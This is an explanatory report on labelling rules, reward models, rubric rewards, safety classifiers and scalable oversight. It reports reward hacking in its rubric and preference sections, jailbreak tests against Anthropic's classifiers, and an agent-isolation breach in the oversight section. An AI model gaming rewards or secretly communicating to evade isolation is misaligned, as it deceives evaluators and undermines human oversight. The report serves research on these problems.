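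One developer wrote eight rules, and their labels were as useful as about 12,000 hand labels. Some rules matched keywords that indicated products and accessories in the category, or accessories outside it. Google's Knowledge Graph, a large database of facts, supplied translations of the keywords in ten languages. The developer also used an internal topic model to identify obviously unrelated content.

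Editing a rule can take less work than relabelling because one edit changes the labels of every example the rule matches. Many rules also stay correct when the definition of a category changes. For example, a rule that excludes articles about football from a product category is correct whether or not the category includes accessories. DryBell could process more than six million examples in under 30 minutes, so a developer could soon see the effect of an edit. New hand labels require revised instructions and trained labellers, and Bach and colleagues write that the full results can take months or longer. The same team oversaw well over 100 classifiers, each with its own training data, so it had good reason to avoid such delays.

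However, the case doesn't directly measure how much time editing rules saves. The old classifier relied on hand labels, so the developer wrote new rules instead of revising existing ones. Bach and colleagues don't report how many hours this took or how often the rules needed changes afterwards. The project's hand labels for development and testing also have to match the current definition, so the next change to it would put many of them in doubt.

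With a prompted language model, the edit may be a single sentence, but the model then has to label every example again. A project as large as Google's would pay the estimated $7,000 after each change. A classifier that takes a written policy as input each time it runs avoids this relabelling, because a new definition doesn't require new training labels.

### Rules that depend on other people's software

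Google's developers needed so few rules because they could use models their colleagues had already built. One team maintained the topic model, and another maintained the models that find names in text. Reusing these models saves work at first, but the rule-writers don't control when the models change.

Suppose that the topic model's owners moved phone cases from "electronics" to "fashion". This might be an improvement for most users, but a rule that treats fashion as unrelated to electronic products would start voting "no" on phone cases, which the wider category was meant to include. The product classifier and the topic classifier both used the topic model, so one update could affect both sets of training labels.

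When two rules use the same resource, a fault in it can also mislead the label model. Return to P, Q and R, and suppose that P and Q look up examples in the same database. After a faulty update, both are wrong on a random fifth of examples, while R is unaffected. P and Q now agree more often than before, and each agrees less often with R. A label model that still assumes independence will misjudge all three:

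| Rule | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 72% | 98% |
| Q | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| R | 70% | 70% | 59% |

P has deteriorated badly but appears to have improved, and R appears to have got worse although it hasn't changed. A team that relied on these estimates might delete R, the only rule the fault didn't affect. Rerunning the rules on stored examples would avoid this mistake, because P's and Q's votes would change and R's would not. The team could also record which resources each rule uses, so that it knows which rules to check after an update.

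Such a fault does less damage when there are more rules and they draw on different sources of information. In Google's project on real-time events, many of the 140 label sources were existing models and classifiers. The engineers found some poor sources among the 140, but Bach and colleagues don't say whether these had deteriorated or had always been poor. They expected managing large networks of classifiers that share knowledge to become a significant area of future work.

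Rules that query a commercial language model have the same weakness, because the provider can update or withdraw the model. Public data can also disappear. Zhang and colleagues built the Amazon31 task in their BoxWRENCH benchmark from a public collection of product reviews that later went offline.

### Repairing old rules

Rules can contain mistakes from the start, and these may go unnoticed for years. Researchers had used one set of rules for chemical–protein relations since at least 2021. When Zhang and colleagues examined it for BoxWRENCH, they found that a rule meant to match "not" could also match "notable", and that a rule based on "induce" was too general to be useful.

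They revised the set of rules with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience who knew chemistry and biology, and read through 250 labelled examples. They added spaces around some keywords so that the rules would no longer match parts of longer words, and removed rules that did badly on the labelled examples. Seven rules now took account of how far apart the chemical and the protein were in the text.

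Coverage on the test set fell from 0.86 to 0.81, but the share of labelled examples with the correct label rose from 0.55 to 0.63. Most of the improvement came from removing wrong labels, which fell from about 39% to 30% of all examples, while correct labels rose from about 47% to 51%.

This revision doubled the crossover point, measured by F1, to about 1,600 hand labels. The gain in accuracy was smaller. With 803 hand labels, a model that also used the revised rules was 77.8% accurate, compared with 77.3% for hand labels alone.

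Because the rules were readable code, Zhang and colleagues could find the fault and fix it by changing a few characters. But the fault had remained in a public benchmark, so readable rules don't always get checked. Tools such as RuleCleaner, by Li, Gilad and colleagues, can automate some of this checking, but a team that wanted to correct for drift would need recent hand labels.

### Using the same rules in another language

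Moving to another language changes all the text but not the definition of each class. Zhang and colleagues tested this with requests to a voice assistant, which they sorted into 18 types. They had rules only for English, so to train a Chinese model, they translated the unlabelled Chinese requests into English with DeepL, an online translator, and applied the rules to the translations. They then attached each label to the original Chinese request. The finished model takes Chinese text as input, so using it doesn't require a translator.

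This worked better than translating each incoming request and giving it to an English model. The crossover point was above 1,000 hand labels for both Chinese and Japanese. For Norwegian, Zhang and colleagues assumed that only a fifth of the unlabelled requests were available, and made up the rest by translating English requests that the rules had already labelled. The crossover point was above 1,500 hand labels.

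The advantage may still have been small near those points. In English, the rules added about six points of accuracy with 127 hand labels, but less than one point with 508. The dataset also contains the same requests in every language, whereas real Norwegian users may ask for different things from English users. Even so, the team gained this benefit without writing any new rules. Google's developer had translated the keywords instead of the data. That takes much less computation, but a keyword translated on its own can lose the meaning it had in context.

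The English rules also helped with the dataset's finer set of classes, which divides the 18 types into 60. Zhang and colleagues used the rules to choose a broad type, then picked one of its narrower types at random. If all 60 were equally common, only 30% of these labels would be correct even if the broad type were always right. The crossover point was still above 500 hand labels, or about eight per narrow type. The model probably learned the broad types from the weak labels and the finer distinctions from the hand labels. Old rules may therefore remain useful when a team splits its classes, whereas the old negative labels became unreliable when Google widened its category.

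### What XCON cost to maintain

None of these projects recorded the hours people spent working on a set of labelling rules over several years. Expert systems, an older technology, provide some evidence of what long-term upkeep can involve. Companies built these programs in the 1980s to make decisions by applying rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. One of the best known was XCON, originally called R1, at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It checked customers' orders for computers, added missing components and worked out where each component should go in the equipment cabinets.

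Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the expert system XCON and delivered it to DEC in 1980 with about 750 rules. According to *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account of his work at DEC, most of the engineers who were to maintain the system had no expertise in AI, and none knew the language in which the rules were written. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could take over, by which time there were about 1,000 rules. DEC later set up a training programme for maintainers, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system, but he gives no figure and does not say how many people maintained XCON.

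*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules after seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. That is around 12 rules per working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it had become increasingly hard to change, so DEC developed a new rule language and began writing a successor in it.

*A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40% to 50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, and reports that some products at the telephone company AT&T changed at close to that rate. The people maintaining AT&T's system found the timing of the changes harder to deal with than the amount. They had to update the system whenever the company changed a product, because otherwise it couldn't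 produce valid orders.

Labelling rules should be easier to maintain than XCON's rules. XCON processed real orders, so a wrong rule could lead to a computer with missing parts. A labelling rule can be wrong on many examples and still be useful, because other rules can outvote it. It also affects the live product only when the team trains a new end model, so fewer repairs are urgent. XCON's rules acted on the results of earlier rules, so changing one could alter what others did. Labelling rules vote separately, so editing one doesn't change the others' votes, although it can change the weights that the label model gives them.

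Sets of labelling rules are usually much smaller as well, but an organisation may have many sets. If Google's team had written ten rules for each of its 100 or more classifiers, it would have had at least 1,000 rules to maintain, about as many as XCON had when DEC's engineers took over. The rules would be simpler than XCON's, but many would depend on the same few internal models.

Labelling rules are in one respect harder to maintain than XCON's rules, because their errors are harder to notice. Someone assembling the computer could discover a faulty XCON order, but an outdated labelling rule only adds wrong labels to a training set, and the team may not notice until it tests the end model on recent hand-labelled data.

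Changes in the law create particular difficulties for rules of either kind. Legislators amend and repeal laws at unpredictable times, and Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) write in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* that the need for updates had limited the practical use of legal expert systems. The BoxWRENCH task on unfair contract terms depends on EU consumer law. If that law changed, a lawyer would have to review both the labelling rules and the hand labels used to test them, even though the contracts and the rules' votes would be the same as before.

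## Rules, rubrics and AI judges as training signals for language models

Chatbot developers want to train a model on judgements of its answers, but the model can write far more answers than people can grade. Many developers therefore write general criteria, have a program or another model apply them, and train on the results.

### Preference data and reward models

The usual training data consists of preferences. Each one is a prompt with two answers and a record of which answer the labeller chose. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, set out the standard way to learn from them. A reward model r gives a score to any answer, and training minimises

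−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the prompt, y₁ is the chosen answer and y₂ is the rejected one. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer is two points ahead, the loss is 0.13.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers receive higher rewards, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback if people choose the preferred answers, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback if a model does.

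Human preferences are often debatable. Tao and Li trained a model with 125 million parameters on some human preferences and used it to label other pairs of answers. A separate reward model scored larger models trained on these labels slightly higher than models trained on people's choices for the same pairs. When the small model's label differed from a person's choice, the small model had picked the better answer nearly half the time.

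The methods below all rely on written criteria or automatic judges, but differ in what people decide in advance and how they check the results.

| Method | Fixed in advance | Who or what applies it | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling functions for preferences | Rules about length, wording and tone | A program and a label model | Preferences kept out of training |
| Rule-based rewards | Yes-or-no statements and a ranking of answers | A language model | Hand-labelled answers and blind human review |
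| Constitutional classifiers | A list of allowed and forbidden content | A model that writes examples, then a trained classifier | Real conversations and human testers |
| Policy-reading classifiers | The text of a policy | A language model, each time it runs | Hand-labelled test cases |
| Rubrics | Criteria and weights for each prompt | A language model, sometimes with code | Other judges and criteria kept out of training |
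| Weaver | A set of existing judges and a procedure for combining them | The judges and a label model | Questions with known answers |

### Labelling functions for preferences

A labelling function for preferences compares two answers and votes for one of them or abstains. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) wrote six to nine such rules for each of four datasets. They first compared chosen and rejected answers in a labelled sample. Chosen answers tended to be longer, harder to read and more positive in tone, with more numbers and more repeated words. They turned each pattern into a rule and built another from phrases that GPT-4 suggested. They then merged the votes using Snorkel's label model.

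In two datasets that GPT-4 labelled, the chosen answers also contained more harmful words than the rejected ones. The team decided against a rule favouring such words because they doubted the pattern would hold elsewhere. An automatic search for accurate rules might have included such a rule.

The rules were weak on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. Choosing the longer answer was right 52% of the time. The most accurate rule, which counted offensive words, was right 60% of the time but labelled only 1.3% of pairs. On MT-Bench, a small dataset labelled mostly by graduate students, choosing the longer answer was right 70% of the time.

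The team trained reward models on some of the original labels, then added labels from the rules. The table gives F1 scores, with the best result for each amount of original data.

| Dataset | Original labels | Original labels only | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14,472 | 59.5 | No gain |
| Anthropic | 7,236 | 56.1 | No gain |
| Anthropic | 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| Anthropic | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
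| UltraFeedback | 4,828 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,419 | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| MT-Bench | 989 | 71.2 | 78.2 |

The gains from the rules shrink as the number of original labels grows, because the reward model becomes more accurate than the rules. On Anthropic's data, the rules' merged labels were right 53% of the time. A reward model trained on 1,448 original labels was about as accurate, so the rules could still help. With ten times as many original labels, the reward model was already more accurate than the rules, and their labels mostly added errors.

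Even the small gains are probably overstated, because they come from the best scores on the evaluation set after the team tried many amounts of rule-labelled data. On the two datasets other than MT-Bench, the best results came from adding the roughly 500 to 2,100 labels in which the label model was most confident, and adding many more usually lowered the score. For MT-Bench, the team generated new pairs of answers and got the best result by adding 16,522 of them, but the evaluation set had only 386 examples and the scores fluctuated widely.

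None of the rules checks whether an answer is true. When a prompt asked for the year in which Nebraska joined the United States, the label model ranked the answer "What year?" above "1867", which is correct. Such mistakes matter more once a chatbot trains on the reward, because it can learn to produce whatever the rules favour. Hauptvogel and colleagues cite earlier research in which most of the improvement in reward came from longer answers.

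### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at OpenAI turned a detailed safety policy into a reward. Vague instructions had caused problems with human annotators. In one experiment, some preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which wouldn't help people in other countries. An earlier method, Constitutional AI, had a model compare answers using general principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful", which left the model to decide what counts as harmful.

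The OpenAI team started with a content policy, which defines unsafe requests, and a behaviour policy, which specifies how the chatbot should respond to each kind of request. The chatbot might comply, refuse briefly or, if someone asks about methods of self-harm, decline with sympathy.

Mu and colleagues broke the policies down into propositions, short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "it contains a short apology", "it refuses the request" or "it criticises the user". They found that language models judge single propositions more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy. A grader language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true of each answer.

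The reward adds these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model, which the team had trained only on helpfulness:

R(p, c) = R₀(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

Here p is the prompt, c is the chatbot's answer, R₀ is the helpfulness score, each φ is a probability from the grader, and each w is a weight. Some φ values combine several propositions, such as the probability that the answer is an ideal refusal.

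To set the weights, the team used a language model to write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The policy determines how they should rank. For each pair, the computer calculates the penalty

max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

and adjusts the weights to make the total penalty as small as possible. The penalty for a pair is zero once the better answer is at least one point ahead.

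An invented example with three propositions shows the effect. The weights are +2 for refusing, −1.5 for criticising the user and −2 for complying.

| Answer to an unsafe request | Helpfulness score | Change from propositions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 1.0 | +2 | 3.0 |
| Refusal that criticises the user | 1.4 | +2 − 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Does what the user asked | 2.0 | −2 | 0.0 |

The helpfulness score alone would rank the answers in the wrong order. The weights reverse the order and leave gaps of more than one point between the answers' scores, so the penalty is zero. In the real system, each type of response had 18 to 23 weights, which a laptop could fit in a few minutes. These weights come from a ranking that people chose in advance, unlike those of a label model.

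The researchers also labelled 518 answers by hand to improve the grader's prompts. For comparison, trained annotators rated four answers to each of the same roughly 6,700 prompts. In the final test, researchers reviewed answers without knowing which model wrote them. The table gives percentages, and F1 combines the two columns before it.

| Training data | No forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
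|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The model trained with rules had the best F1 score, but F1 weights both kinds of error equally. The model trained on human ratings was safer. On 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection, it avoided forbidden content 99.8% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with rules. A developer who worried most about dangerous answers might accept its extra refusals.

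The human annotators had also supplied too few examples in which an unnecessary refusal got a low rating. After the first training run on their ratings, the chatbot refused every harmless request in the evaluation set, and the team had to correct the data before making the comparison. The rules avoided this problem because the team could choose exactly which mistakes to include in the synthetic answers.

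Rule-based rewards can also partly make up for old labels. When Mu and colleagues added them to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, the chatbot became safer and its unnecessary refusals fell by 10%. The chatbot still needed another round of training.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

A developer can also use written criteria to create labelled examples from scratch. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that screen what users ask and what Claude answers. The written criteria, called a constitution, list classes of allowed content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard gas.

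A language model writes many requests and answers for every class on the list. Each example is labelled with the class it was meant to represent, so nobody has to label it afterwards. The labels can be wrong if the model doesn't follow its instructions. It may refuse to write a forbidden answer that the training data needs, for example, so another prompted model filters out such refusals. The team translates and rephrases the examples to add variety, then trains the classifiers on the results. The training data also includes harmless requests written by a contractor, to make the classifiers less likely to block ordinary questions.

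Rule-writers often struggle to describe the negative class, so these constitutions describe harmless content in detail. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available classifier of the same type, has a constitution of 46 files, 17 of which cover only harmless content. Together they contain 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Files on harmful topics also describe the legitimate uses closest to each forbidden one. Writing and maintaining thousands of subcategories takes much more work than writing ten labelling rules.

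Anthropic's first prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. The next version blocked over 95% of 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, compared with 14% for Claude alone. It increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

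Human testers challenged the filters more than the generated examples did. In a week-long public test, four of 339 participants got past the filters on all eight test questions.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor that needs less computation. A small classifier uses Claude's internal activity to screen every exchange, then passes suspicious ones to a more accurate system that requires more computation. A false alarm at the first stage adds some computation but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. During a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

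### Classifiers that read the policy

A language model can also read the policy along with each message and decide whether the message complies, so a change to the policy takes effect without retraining. OpenAI used this approach in its grader for rule-based rewards, which it prompted with descriptions of the content and behaviour policies and instructed to answer "yes" or "no".

The accuracy of such a classifier depends on the model. On the 518 hand-labelled answers, the smallest of four OpenAI graders was right 44% of the time and the largest 94%. The developers also used these answers to tune the prompts, so accuracy on new cases may be lower. A team that rewrites its policy can skip retraining, but it still needs to test the new wording on examples labelled under the new policy.

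Reading the policy every time also takes computation. With a 2,000-word policy and a 50-word message, the model processes 41 times as much text as it would for the message alone, unless the system can store and reuse its work on the policy. Anthropic's developers first tried classifiers that relied on prompts. According to the paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they chose trained ones because training let them correct weaknesses systematically and could greatly reduce computing costs. A policy-reading classifier is more attractive when the policy changes often or there are few messages to check.

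### Rubrics as rewards

Programs can check whether a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests, but they can't easily check medical advice. For tasks like medical advice, developers have a language model grade answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and use the grade as a reward.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models wrote a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, using reference answers in place of expert guidance. Each criterion was marked "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall". The researchers either added up the grades for each criterion or gave a model the whole rubric and asked for one overall score.

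*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a common formula for adding up the grades:

R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_Ks_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Here s is 1 if the judge decides an answer meets a criterion and 0 if not, and w is the criterion's weight. Some rubrics give negative weights to undesirable content. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), code checks criteria that have an exact answer, such as a multiple-choice letter or a time, and a language model judges the rest.

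Expert-written rubrics can produce modest gains at low cost. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an experiment with 402 prompts, each with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria. During training, the average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. The judge cost about $12. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and facts remained unmet. A check with a different judge also showed a gain, but the result was inconclusive.

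A worse answer can also score higher. Suppose a rubric for a question about sudden chest pain gives five points for advising the reader to call an ambulance, three for listing warning signs and two for explaining possible causes. A short answer that only advises calling an ambulance scores 0.5. A long answer that explains the causes, lists the signs and mentions the ambulance in its last paragraph scores 1.0, although it could delay the reader's call for help.

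*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this problem in medical consultations. After a model was trained on a rubric that added up points, its score for covering the required content rose by five points. Its score for appropriateness, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell by 28 points to less than half its original level. In one answer, the advice to seek emergency care first appeared after about 2,000 characters.

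The researchers also had two judges compare pairs of answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is from the same family as the judge used in training, preferred the untrained model's answer in about two-thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in nearly all of them. A team that tests with a judge closely related to its training judge could therefore underestimate the damage.

Errors in a rubric do more harm when the rubric is used as a reward than similar errors do in a labelling function. A faulty labelling function mislabels existing examples that match it. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers and training reinforces those that score well, so the model can gradually find and exploit gaps in the rubric.

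Developers can look for this by comparing the training judge with a stronger one. *Rubric Dropout* tracks how often the training judge accepts a criterion that the stronger judge rejects. The stronger judge also makes mistakes. A constant bias can't explain why its scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, but a bias that depends on the style of the answers, such as scoring long answers too low, could explain it, so some human review is still useful.

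Several methods are meant to prevent the problem. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out some of the criteria at random in each training step, so the model can't keep adapting to the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flaws in the rubric before training begins. A team can also choose its judge more carefully. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares possible judges with the majority vote of a panel on 1,000 medical and 1,000 scientific prompts. This comparison can identify an unreliable judge, but not a mistake that most of the panel shares.

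### Weaver: combining judges with a label model

A team can combine many judges and estimate how much to trust each, instead of choosing one. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) do this with Weaver, a system that picks the best of several answers to a question. Weaver doesn't train the model that writes the answers, but the researchers suggest that its labels could also serve as training data.

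In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets. MATH500 contains mathematics problems, and the other three contain multiple-choice questions on science and other academic subjects. On average, at least one of the 100 answers was right for 91.9% of questions, but the most common answer was right for only 72.2%. The team calls this shortfall the generation–verification gap. Some of the right answers to multiple-choice questions are probably lucky guesses, so even an excellent judge of reasoning might not close the gap completely.

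Weaver uses 33 existing models, called verifiers, as voters. Some are reward models that score an answer, and others are language models that judge it right or wrong. The largest has 72 billion parameters.

Reward models use different scales, so Weaver converts their scores to a range from 0 to 1, then uses a threshold to turn each score into a vote. It sets the threshold using hand labels for 1% of the test questions, which is five to seven questions for most datasets. It also uses these labels to estimate how many answers are right. Since each question has a known final answer, one label is enough to mark all 100 attempts at it.

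In one test, a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave an average accuracy of 79.0%, and thresholds based on labels for 5% of the questions raised it to 87.5%. The paper gives two figures for thresholds based on labels for 1% of the questions, 84.5% in one table and 87.5% in another. Converting scores to votes also discards information. Among classifiers trained on correct labels, one that used the original scores was 2.9 to 4.9 percentage points more accurate on these datasets than one that used votes.

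Weaver then removes verifiers that almost always give the same vote. When between 20% and 80% of the answers are right, it drops any verifier that accepts fewer than 20% or more than 80% of the answers. This step raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. Most of the gain came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%.

The team had already excluded reward models that ranked answers no better than chance on the benchmarks' training sets. That check also needs correct answers, so Weaver relies on more labelled data than the 1%.

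A label model then estimates how often each remaining verifier accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, assuming that the verifiers make mistakes independently. Weaver uses these estimates to pick the answer most likely to be right. The table shows the percentage of questions where each method chose a right answer.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
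| First answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Most common answer | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Average of ten leading reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| At least one right answer in 100 | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

Weaver scored 15.5 points higher than choosing the most common answer and closed almost four-fifths of the gap. Its average score was also one point higher than that of OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025 that answered each question once.

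Learned weights account for only a small part of this gain. As with labelling functions, a simple average of good voters is hard to beat. The majority-voting baseline picks the most common of Llama's 100 answers and uses no verifiers. The average of ten reward models is also a weak baseline, because the team chose the models from a general leaderboard. In a table elsewhere in the paper, a better unweighted combination of verifiers averages 85.3%, compared with 87.9% for Weaver. The weights added seven points on GPQA Diamond, but three points or less on two other sets and nothing on MMLU College.

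The label model has a clearer advantage over supervised methods when correct labels are scarce. A standard classifier trained on the verifiers' scores, with labels for 1% of the questions, reached 70.5% on MATH500, 55.9% on GPQA Diamond and 72.1% on MMLU Pro. Weaver was 16 to 23 percentage points more accurate across the three benchmarks.

Combining different verifiers helped more than running one verifier several times. On GPQA Diamond, the best single reward model selected a correct answer for 58.4% of questions. Running it with five different prompts lowered this to 55.3%, while combining the five best reward models raised it to 64.1%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the correct answers to identify the best models, so a team without labels should expect lower figures. Gains eventually shrank as they added more verifiers, which they attribute to biases the verifiers share on hard questions.

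Weaver was less successful with smaller models. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote 100 answers to each question and the verifiers were no larger, Weaver chose a correct answer for 70.0% of questions. The most common answer was correct for 57.2%, and at least one of the 100 answers was correct for 97.4%.

Running all the verifiers takes about 35 times as much computation as writing the 100 answers. The team therefore trained a small model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probabilities from a question and an answer. This is the same step as training an end model on probabilistic labels. The small model learned from 80% of the questions in each dataset, and the team tested it on the rest:

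| Model | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, trained on 5% of questions | 78.4 | 42.6 | 83.5 | 69.2 |
| Small model, trained on 20% | 83.9 | 52.7 | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Small model, trained on 80% | 91.4 | 71.8 | 93.1 | 87.8 |
| All of Weaver's verifiers | 93.4 | 73.2 | 94.9 | 90.2 |

With the most training data, the small model came within 2.4 points of the full system on every dataset. It reduced the computation needed to check answers by 99.97%, and the total computation, including writing the answers, by about 97%. But when trained on only 5% of the questions, it did no better than taking Llama's first answer. A team would have to run the full system on hundreds of questions before it could switch to the small model, and these tests don't show whether the small model works on other subjects.

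### Using a label model to check the answers

Tests of AI judges depend on correct answer keys, and a label model can help find mistakes in them. *SALUS* does this for database-query benchmarks, which pair each question with a reference query that is supposed to be correct. Four language models from different companies write their own queries, and labelling functions then vote on whether the reference is correct.

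Some of the rules compare the results of the queries, and others compare their structure. A third kind checks the question for phrases such as "how many", which usually calls for a query that counts something. The label model combines the rules' votes, and SALUS uses the tasks with the most confident labels to learn which language models are reliable on which kinds of query. SALUS needs no hand labels for training.

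On 298 tasks that people had checked, SALUS found errors with an F1 of 91.9, compared with 89.0 for a majority vote of the four models. It estimates that 37% of the reference queries are wrong in BIRD, a widely used benchmark, and 27% in Spider, another benchmark. A manual check of 200 BIRD tasks found errors in 68 (34%), which supports the first estimate. Of those 68 errors, 47 remained after experts revised the benchmark in November 2025.

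With so many errors, small differences on a leaderboard mean little. The researchers calculate that one system must outscore another on BIRD by more than about five points to be considered reliably better. The leading system could not be distinguished from the next 20.

SALUS can also treat a correct reference as an error when the models share a misunderstanding. If four models are each right 65% of the time and make independent mistakes, the chance that all four are wrong is 1.5%. But language models often make the same mistakes, so the real chance is probably higher. An ambiguous question could lead all four models to the same wrong query, and people would still have to decide what the question meant.

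## What rules written in advance can and cannot do for oversight

In most of the projects described so far, an expert could have labelled any single case but had no time to label them all. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered whether labelling rules could also help to train autonomous agents, which take many actions in pursuit of a goal. One of their examples is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its reward would depend on how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that after every training attempt, so developers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot may then learn to hide the mess under a rug. Amodei and colleagues call the problem of training a system with so little careful evaluation "scalable oversight".

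"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly proposed evaluating a small share of an agent's attempts carefully and letting the agent learn which easily observed signals predict the result. It suggested weak supervision as a complement. People would supply noisy hints about many decisions at once, as users of the DeepDive system did when they wrote rules that each produced many weak labels. The paper gives this suggestion one paragraph and reports no experiment on rules. The difficulty it identifies is that feedback to agents is more interactive, and their data may violate the usual assumption that examples are independent draws from a fixed source, since a robot's actions, for example, affect what it sees next.

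As Mallen and Belrose point out, the 2016 paper treats scalable oversight as a problem of reducing cost. Bowman, Askell and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. Weak supervision has often reduced costs, but it has a much shorter record on tasks where even an expert with unlimited time couldn't judge the answer.

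The claim that instructions fixed in advance can oversee learned systems at scale depends on five premises:

1. People can state what they want before they see the system's behaviour.
2. Errors in the statement show up without correct answers.
3. The trained system learns what people meant and not the errors in their statement.
4. Training does not push the system towards cases that the rules miss.
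5. People can still check the result.

### Stating what people want in advance

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites Constitutional AI as evidence that written principles can replace part of the continuous human judgement in training. Fixed rules can also prevent accidents. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter that switches to a set climbing routine whenever it flies too close to the ground. They argue that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. They think it unlikely that anyone could write a rule against every possible failure of an agent that runs a power grid.

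People may also be unsure of their own criteria until they see some results. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine developers use a tool that turns written criteria into automatic checks. The developers judged the output of a language model that picked out names from tweets. At least five changed their criteria while grading, adding new ones when they saw new kinds of mistakes and reinterpreting old ones. Two participants at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns.

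Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but could only work out those criteria by grading. The researchers doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because they were adapting their standards to the outputs they were grading.

That adaptation can also be a reason to settle the criteria early. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that some themes became less common in people's criteria after they reviewed outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. It questions how much of the drift is genuine. The two developers who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised what they really wanted or become used to the model's mistakes. A standard written beforehand at least makes the change visible.

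The usual compromise is to draft the criteria, try them on a sample, revise them and then apply them widely. Experts write labelling functions in much the same way. Later cases may still differ from the sample. In the study behind *ValiAssist* (2026), a tool for checking AI-written feedback on students' programs, instructors couldn't tell whether a criterion based on one case would hold for others, so they hesitated to use it at scale. The tool therefore shows which passages each criterion matches and lets instructors refine the criterion by adding examples.

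A sample can't contain behaviour that has not happened yet, and agents sometimes do things nobody planned for. For example, OpenAI meant to isolate agents from one another during an evaluation, but they found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

A rule against everything unfamiliar would be too broad, because some surprises are welcome. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo won a game partly through a move that hardly any human expert would have chosen. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) argues that an agent has to understand its user's intentions to avoid unwanted solutions, such as exploiting a bug in a simulator. The first premise is therefore fairly safe for a familiar task after a round of testing, but much weaker for an agent with many ways to act.

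### Finding errors without correct answers

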